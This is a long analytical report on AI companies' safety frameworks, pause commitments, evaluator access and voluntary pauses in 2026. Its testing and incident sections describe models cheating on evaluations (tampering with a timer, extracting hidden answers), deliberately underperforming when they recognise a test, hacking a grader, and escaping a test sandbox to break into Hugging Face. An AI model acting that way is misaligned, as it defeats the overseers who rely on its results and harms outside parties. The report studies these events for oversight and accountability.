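Anthropic is probably right that one company's pause would do less good than a common rule. But in Gan's model of three competing developers, a developer that slowed down alone still achieved about a quarter of the risk reduction of a common rule. A pause can also have effects that the model leaves out, such as alarming a government into acting. Anthropic's argument therefore supports some flexibility about how long to pause, but it doesn't show that pausing alone would be useless.

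### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic retained two conditional promises to delay development and deployment. Both concern "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has "strong evidence" that every competitor at this level can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

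Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic expects. The promises also don't apply when Anthropic is unsure about its competitors' safeguards. Suppose it has three close competitors and is 90% confident in the safeguards of each. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three have good safeguards is about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). That is hardly strong evidence, so Anthropic could go ahead without waiting.

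Anthropic replaced the old promise with more disclosure. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining which dangers its models pose and why the benefits justify them. If its argument depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This rule gives the trust a more direct say over a safety decision than its power to elect directors does. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. An outside expert must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has withheld important information from the public version.

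This could be a real check, because a trustee would have to personally endorse the claim that a dangerous model is acceptable since others are just as bad. But the trust can't prevent Anthropic from changing the rule. The board approves changes after consulting the trust, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish them until the day they take effect.

Anthropic has used this freedom often. In April 2026, it added a sentence clarifying that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which was already true. Later that month, it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, a modest improvement. In May, it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

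### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place. If the risk was still critical with safeguards, OpenAI could continue only with work that made the model safer. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written soon afterwards, notes that OpenAI would test for dangerous abilities at least every time effective compute doubled.

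OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chose, made the decisions. Management appointed a Safety Advisory Group from across the company, which gave recommendations but couldn't delay a decision. The board could reverse management's decisions. OpenAI called pausing a last resort that might still be necessary, and planned yearly safety drills that would include practising how to withstand business pressure.

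In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework*, keeping only two levels, High and Critical. Before releasing a model at the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

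The rule for Critical models is strict, but OpenAI could easily escape it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, points out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified what it would do if a model reached the Critical level. OpenAI would have to stop until it had a standard, but it could write one itself, and its own management would decide whether that standard was good enough.

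At least one change made the framework stricter. In 2023, one way for a model to reach the Critical level for hacking was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which hardly any system could do. In 2025, a model could reach that level by doing this in many well-defended critical systems. The new definition, which OpenAI later applied to Astra, made a halt more likely. But OpenAI also stopped tying its tests to growth in computing power. It promised instead to test every frontier model before release, and to test much more capable agents that it used only internally. If its forecasts suggested a severe risk, it would also choose a point during development to run tests.

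OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework and into other policies, arguing that the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm.

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" the release. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

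### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may have been at that level, OpenAI announced that it "will evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Two weeks later, when it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, it had not published the update and still linked to its April 2025 announcement of the framework.

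On 28 September, OpenAI set out early guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". By 18 November, it had a working system. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before internal use and again before release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves tools. But as of early December, it had apparently not published the rewritten framework.

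The delay matters because a blog post describes what a company does now, while a framework sets out what it will do next time. For example, OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations, so outsiders can't tell when the group must be involved. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with new laws. It covers some of the same topics, but OpenAI intends to keep the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements.

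OpenAI may also have fewer people to carry out its promises. Its 2023 framework assigned a dedicated Preparedness team to run tests and report monthly to management and the board. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* states as fact that the team was dissolved, but it is safer to treat the question as open because OpenAI denies it.

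Still, OpenAI's existing rules seem to have had some effect. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI might have done so anyway after its models broke into Hugging Face. But it did slow down without waiting for its rivals, which Anthropic had warned half a year earlier could make the world less safe.

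### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further refinement. If a model neared a dangerous level of ability before safeguards were ready, DeepMind would pause development or deployment, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests. In February 2025, DeepMind added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic made the same argument a year later and attracted far more attention.

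DeepMind's framework is vague about which of the company's internal councils can order a halt. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) quotes a passage in which DeepMind lists three councils only as examples of bodies that approve the response to a warning. Later updates extended the framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue their own goals, and internal deployment.

In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. If a model would give an attacker significant help without uniquely enabling the attack, Meta said it would not release the model until it had reduced the risk.

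The word "uniquely" makes Meta's rule depend on what rivals release, even though no separate clause mentions them. If another company releases a model that can help with the same attack, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables it, so the rule doesn't require Meta to stop. OpenAI avoids this problem in its threshold for basic biological and chemical weapons by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release can therefore affect only which safeguards OpenAI requires once a model has crossed the threshold, not the threshold itself.

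xAI published a draft in February 2025, just in time for the Paris summit, and promised a final version within three months. It took six. The final version set numerical limits, such as a maximum rate at which a model may answer dangerous questions, and allowed for temporarily shutting down a running system in an emergency. This is more concrete than many other frameworks. However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no procedure at xAI that linked a breach of its limits to a decision about release. A precise number is of little use if nothing follows when a model exceeds it.

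### How far companies kept their pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) grades the sixteen signatories of the 2023 White House pledges on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

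These scores are best read as a measure of openness, because a company could have excellent security and still get zero if it published nothing about it. Low scores are a problem even if the companies were doing the work, since a promise that outsiders can't check does little to reassure rivals or the public.

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a framework by February 2025. This promise is easy to check, and a framework takes little effort to write. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Chinese company Z.ai, which signed under its former name Zhipu, still had none in mid-2026, well over a year after the deadline. The institute also urged the French company Mistral, another signatory that was equally late, to publish a full one.

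Companies sometimes report their own lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that it had completed one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for getting a model to perform its best, an omission that could make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. It deserves credit for publishing them, but a company's own list of lapses is weak evidence that nothing worse happened. Since October 2024, Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review about once a year. The reviewer will check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

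OpenAI has so far kept part of a more recent promise. On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four respected organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. The agreements are only a first phase, so OpenAI could still deliver the rest.

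### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, regularly grades AI companies on safety. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five companies completed. The table shows each company's overall grade and its grades in two of the six areas. "Existential safety" refers to preparations for AI that could escape human control.

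| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

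The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the best grade for its safety framework only months after the company dropped its promise to pause. The grade also reflects factors such as how detailed a framework is and whether outsiders audit it, so it shouldn't be taken as a measure of a company's willingness to stop.

The most important finding here is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approached danger thresholds. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further, accusing companies of now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim is too sweeping for the industry as a whole, but it has some basis in Anthropic's policy, which allows the company to release a model that poses significant risks in absolute terms if it adds little to the danger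 from other developers' models.

The institute is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said alongside the results that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

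A less worried panel might well have given higher grades, since the reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator. The finding about pause pledges depends much less on their opinions, because anyone can compare Anthropic's 2024 and 2026 policies or read OpenAI's clause about rivals. The index covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so it leaves out OpenAI's decisions to slow down in August and September.

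### Promises that depend on rivals

A promise with a clause about rivals can be better than an unconditional one. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, two firms keep each other slow because each will race if the other does. A firm that promised to hold back whatever happened would give its rival no such reason to do the same. An unconditional promise is also of little use if nobody believes it, and few people expected a company to stay paused for years while competitors took its customers.

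In its new policy, Anthropic at least tells governments openly that it won't keep risks low by itself if other developers don't. A legislator who believed the old promise might have seen less need for a law. Anthropic also recommends that third parties judge the safety of all frontier developers.

But the details of a clause matter a lot, especially what a company must do when it is unsure about its rivals. OpenAI must keep its safeguards until it has confirmed that a competitor released a dangerous model without them. Anthropic has to wait only if it has strong evidence that its competitors are careful or far behind. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models, so they will usually be unsure. In that situation OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards, while Anthropic could go ahead. OpenAI's clause is therefore much closer to how firms behave in the pacing model, where they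 hold back until they see a rival speed up.

OpenAI's clause could let it lower its requirements to just above those of the least careful developer. Suppose OpenAI requires a misuse filter that stops 99 out of 100 attacks, and a competitor releases an equally dangerous model whose filter stops 60. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 61 and still be more protective, provided it judged that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The clause leaves that judgement to OpenAI and has no rule for raising the requirement again if the competitor improves. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses safeguards, so rivals can influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or making the public admission it requires.

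A strict promise also gives engineers a strong reason to finish safeguards on time, because the company can't release its next model until they are ready. Anthropic counts this effect among the successes of its old policy. It hopes to preserve the effect by publishing safety goals and grading its own progress, but these goals are "not hard commitments", and missing one wouldn't delay a model. The pressure to fund safety work and finish it on time will therefore probably be weaker.

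Even an unconditional promise is weak if a company loses little by changing it, and so far companies seem to have lost little. Anthropic lost some trust among people who follow AI safety closely when it dropped its best-known safety promise. But its revenue grew rapidly over the next nine months, and it then raised $81.3 billion from investors. Some large customers may have cared about the promise, but there is little sign that many left over it.

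## Testing in practice: time, access and disclosure

A company can spend less time on safety testing without changing its safety framework, because the frameworks mostly cover how often the company will test, not how long testers will have. Most public information about testing time comes from outside testers, since companies rarely publish how long their own staff spend testing.

### From six months to a few days

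In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its testing from months to days, citing eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside. They said testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023 and discovered some worrying abilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester's view that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less".

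The sources also criticised the tests themselves. OpenAI had promised to test how dangerous someone could make its models by fine-tuning them for misuse, for example by training a copy further on biology data. It had done this only with older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A former employee objected that OpenAI was testing checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model, instead of the version customers would get.

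OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning tests and that it documented its methods openly, but this did not properly answer the critics, who were complaining about a promise.

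Some testers had only days, but METR had three weeks with o3 before its release, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*. That was long enough to catch the model cheating in about 1–2% of test runs. In one run, o3 had to write a fast program but instead tampered with the timer so that it showed very short times. Six months is also a generous baseline, because GPT-4 was a bigger step than most later models.

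### Outside testing in 2026

Testers made similar complaints in July 2026, when some told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks to study a new model. They often had to share a single connection with other testers, and a cap on requests kept them from running large tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed this to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers "have to stay on their good side". In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade says the usual notice before a release is 10 to 14 days.

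Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, under which testing a substantially new system often takes at least 20 business days. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* finds the same figure in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests for biological risks, five business days to test Astra, but SecureBio ended up with four and narrowed its assessment.

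METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days, but only to assess how much the model could speed up AI research. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists the versions OpenAI provided but not how long it had access to them. GPT-5 apparently had the longest documented access period of any recent model. METR used that time to examine whether GPT-5 could automate AI research, copy itself and survive outside human control, or carry out sabotage, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*.

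METR got much deeper access in an exercise unrelated to a launch. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers four weeks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

| Model | Outside tester and time | What it tested | Results at release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | METR, 3 weeks | Autonomous work and cheating | Yes |
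| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR, longest documented window | AI research, escape from control, sabotage | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research's *Scheming research* gives no length | Misaligned behaviour | Apollo declined to give a formal assessment |
| Four companies' internal models, February–March 2026 | METR, 4-week assessment | Risks from agents working inside the companies | Not linked to a release |
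| GPT-5.6 Sol, summer 2026 | METR, length not published | Long software tasks | Yes, but with no reliable measurement |
| Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio, 4 business days | Biological abilities | Public by late September |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR, 10 business days | Speeding up AI research | Yes |

These cases are too few and too different to show a trend, and they leave out evaluators who published nothing. They do show that outside evaluators often get less time than their own standard recommends.

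Twenty business days can seem long relative to OpenAI's release schedule. According to Apollo Research's list, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and GPT-5.4 on 5 March, about 20 business days later. A short test may be enough for a small update, since testers can use what they learned from the previous model. A short test is harder to defend for Astra, which was a big enough advance to reach OpenAI's Critical level for hacking.

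### Late and missing reports

Some companies have released models without a safety report. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report about six weeks later. When a company defines "frontier model" or "full release" for itself, it also decides when it has to publish a report.

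A company can also publish a system card on time but leave important evidence for later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, but its report on the model's sabotage risk is dated 11 February. METR (2026) saw an unredacted version and published its review on 12 March. On 8 May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risk of Opus 4.6 automating AI research. By then, customers had been using the model for three months. METR expected Anthropic to update both reports, so the reviews may have improved later decisions, but they came too late to affect this release.

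Reports published on time sometimes contain unwelcome results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on release day, reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one comparison. Anthropic ran that test without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. However, NPR found that system cards often give few details of how a company reached its results. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for AI evaluators, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now".

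### Whether shorter tests are worse

The number of days spent on testing is a crude measure of how much was done, because software can do much of the work in parallel. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes an Anthropic employee launching a thousand copies of a model at once in 2024, each instructed to break into a simulated target. One copy reported success within minutes. If a company also tests snapshots throughout training, its staff may need only a few days at the end to check that the finished model behaves like the last snapshot.

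Outside testers benefit less from this if the company limits their requests. Suppose a test needs 2,000 runs of an hour each. It takes 20 hours with 100 copies running at once, but more than eight days if a cap allows only ten, even if they run nonstop. A company could therefore make a five-day test much more useful by raising the cap.

People still have to design new tests and work out what the results mean, and they can't do that a hundred times faster. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers investigated and spent a total of six days at the company, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' reports often lacked key details, were wrong or overconfident, or were very hard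 to understand. Models have also sometimes underperformed on safety work without reporting it, which is another reason not to assume automated testing can replace human testers.

Newer models also recognise tests more often. Apollo found that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed and showed strong signs of recognising that it was being tested. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness it had observed. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken significant time to develop. This is the clearest case in which more time, not just more computing power, could have given the public an assessment.

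METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these numbers reliable and judged the danger partly from other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

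That depends heavily on the company's honesty. METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, and the long-term trend in AI abilities supported this. But the test that was supposed to provide independent evidence had mostly failed, and running it for longer would have had the same problem.

Many tests have also become too easy to distinguish between the best models, and harder replacements are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a benchmark built from serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of 20 would cost $1–2 million before anyone ran a test. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

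All this makes OpenAI's 2025 defence less convincing than it was at the time. Automation saves time when testers know what to measure and can trust the results. But testers increasingly need time to invent tests that a model won't recognise or cheat on, and short deadlines cut this work first.

### Testing before a company uses its own model

METR has argued since January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release, while only the company's staff use them (METR, *Updates*). Someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model itself could do damage, as happened at Hugging Face. Testing before internal deployment could catch some of these dangers before the model gets access to the company's code and computers.

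Early results are also easier to act on. Two weeks before a launch, a bad result threatens sales the company is already counting on. During training, engineers can change the model or improve its safeguards before anyone has announced a launch date. Outside testers would probably persuade a company more easily at that stage, but the model would still change afterwards, so they would have to repeat some tests.

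OpenAI reviews its models for safety before internal use and before release. It now also tests them during training and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sealed systems where it trains new ones. OpenAI runs these tests itself, but outsiders have begun to examine similar systems. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Later that year, another METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses.

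METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives another reason for this kind of access. Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which METR found reassuring because a company that notices ordinary cheating would probably notice something worse. If a later model hardly misbehaved, METR would have to ask whether it had become safer or had learned to hide its misbehavior. METR doesn't think an ordinary pre-release test could determine this, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

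### Who decides what testers can publish

Outside testers usually sign confidentiality agreements. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts, which treat anything an unreleased model produces as confidential. Testers need OpenAI's written approval to publish work based on that material, but they can publish freely about the version that goes on sale. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it has the final say on which of the testers' findings go into its system cards.

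These rules let a company hide a bad result until after launch, but there is little public evidence that OpenAI has used them this way. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review its Sol report only for secrets, and METR didn't change any conclusions because of that review. It still warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic also had the chance to edit METR's summary of the Opus 5.5 tests, and METR approved the final text.

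Money and friendship can also affect a tester's judgement. OpenAI offers all its outside testers payment or free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the results. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access to unreleased models and free computing. METR disclosed in one report that it shares a building with some AI company employees and that some of the people involved had close personal relationships with company staff.

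Such ties would be hard to avoid entirely. NPR reports that only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work, and people with the right skills have often worked at AI companies or with people who do. The companies' power to refuse access next time is probably a bigger problem than personal ties, because it affects every evaluator, including those without such ties.

### Evaluators inside the companies

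In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic started in September with the consulting firm Accenture, an odd choice because the two already had a joint business selling Anthropic's AI to other firms. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

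METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. Six METR employees have company laptops and office space, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can publish their findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models work. METR may say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

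UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access that Anthropic gives evaluators. Only METR has the top level. Evaluators at the middle level get more information than ordinary testers and can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, run narrow tests and need permission to publish.

A METR investigation shows how much access can matter. In its September system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that its own measures didn't show AI doubling the pace of the company's progress for a sustained period, and that outside tests supported this. METR had based its test on ten business days with the model. About six weeks later, it published a deep-access investigation that had taken months. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing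 about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration had probably already been crossed.

The two findings don't flatly contradict each other. METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to three times the earlier rate, and it covered unreleased models. But METR's researchers hadn't expected such a large effect, and without access to those models they could have missed the acceleration. The report also shows the limits of the arrangement, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions, including an analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Outsiders would need that analysis to judge how urgent the danger is.

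OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. thezvi quotes the terms for each of the four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to work secretly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. A broader test of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on an agreement about its scope.
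- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research group, has six weeks to check the quality of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training. It will publish some of what it learns.

OpenAI can remove confidential information from the reports and ask for a delay in publication. It can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say that it refused.

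The evaluators also have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that ordinary employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

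An evaluator who sees only what the company has selected may answer a narrow question well and still miss a problem elsewhere. None of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with outside evaluators, reportedly over how they shared information. Whether or not they were justified, the dismissals could make other employees more reluctant to talk to the evaluators, including those on the approved list.

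### Whether competition has shortened testing

The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed the shorter tests on OpenAI's wish to keep up with competitors such as Google, Meta and xAI. They were in a good position to notice pressure, but most of them probably didn't see how management set the release dates. A few months earlier, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo had given Mint a general warning that, without firm rules, "it is easy to do motivated reasoning" and cut testing short to stay in the race.

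On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the same day. If Anthropic chose the date to keep up with OpenAI, competition may be the reason the public has no such assessment. But there is no public evidence of how Anthropic chose the date, and Apollo might have needed more time than any company would have given.

Shorter tests could also have other causes. Companies now release more models, and each is often a smaller advance than GPT-4 was. Computing power is scarce, and giving more people access to an unreleased model for longer makes a leak more likely. A company with no competitors might shorten outside tests for any of these reasons.

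Competition doesn't always reduce scrutiny. Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access after Anthropic had offered it, and OpenAI might have offered less if its main rival had offered nothing. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra shortly after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, even though it had a strong commercial reason to hurry.

Better evidence would be an internal message showing that a company moved a launch forward because of a rival and cut testing to fit. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could reveal such messages. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". So far this is only an allegation, and no one has publicly shown that competition caused a particular cut in testing.

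Researchers could also compare, across many releases, how long the same evaluator had for similar tests when a rival had just launched a model and when none had. Suppose a company usually gave METR 20 days, but only ten when a rival had launched a model in the previous fortnight. If that happened over a dozen or more releases, and the rushed models were as new and capable as the others, competition would be the most likely cause. SecureBio published both how much time a company promised it and how much it got, but few evaluators do, so there isn't yet enough data to make this comparison.

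## Case reports: stops that companies chose themselves

There is now a fair amount of direct evidence about what companies do once they know they have a problem, though nobody has shown that a rival's launch cut short a particular test. Between July and November 2026, without any government ordering them to, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, postponed a new training run and held back models they had planned to sell.

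Voluntary stops used to be rare. OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model for most of 2019 because it feared misuse. In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed an open-weight model to allow more safety tests, since OpenAI could not recall the weights once they were released. The company released the model about a month later.

Anthropic gave up more when it restricted Mythos to selected partners in April 2026. Amodei later wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic by Tech Trenches). Anthropic released a version with stronger safeguards to the public in June, and an executive told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it.

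### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, without the safeguards it uses in its products. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

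Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Redwood Research, which helped investigate, thought the agents were chasing a high score and had no longer-term scheme.

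OpenAI first stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

Meanwhile, on 6 August, OpenAI concluded from new tests that it could not rule out that Astra, which had played no part in the breach, had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. Staff had to pause any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI made this public the next day, and a White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the government of its plan to delay the release.

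OpenAI kept selling its existing models, did smaller training runs and continued work on Astra wherever the new controls were in place. It moved safety and alignment research to the secure systems first, so this work was among the earliest to resume.

OpenAI set the conditions for resuming and judged for itself whether it had met them. It required stronger isolation for any program a model writes, so that one compromised machine would no longer give a model access to the internet or other internal networks. It also wanted better evidence that its models behaved as intended during training. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

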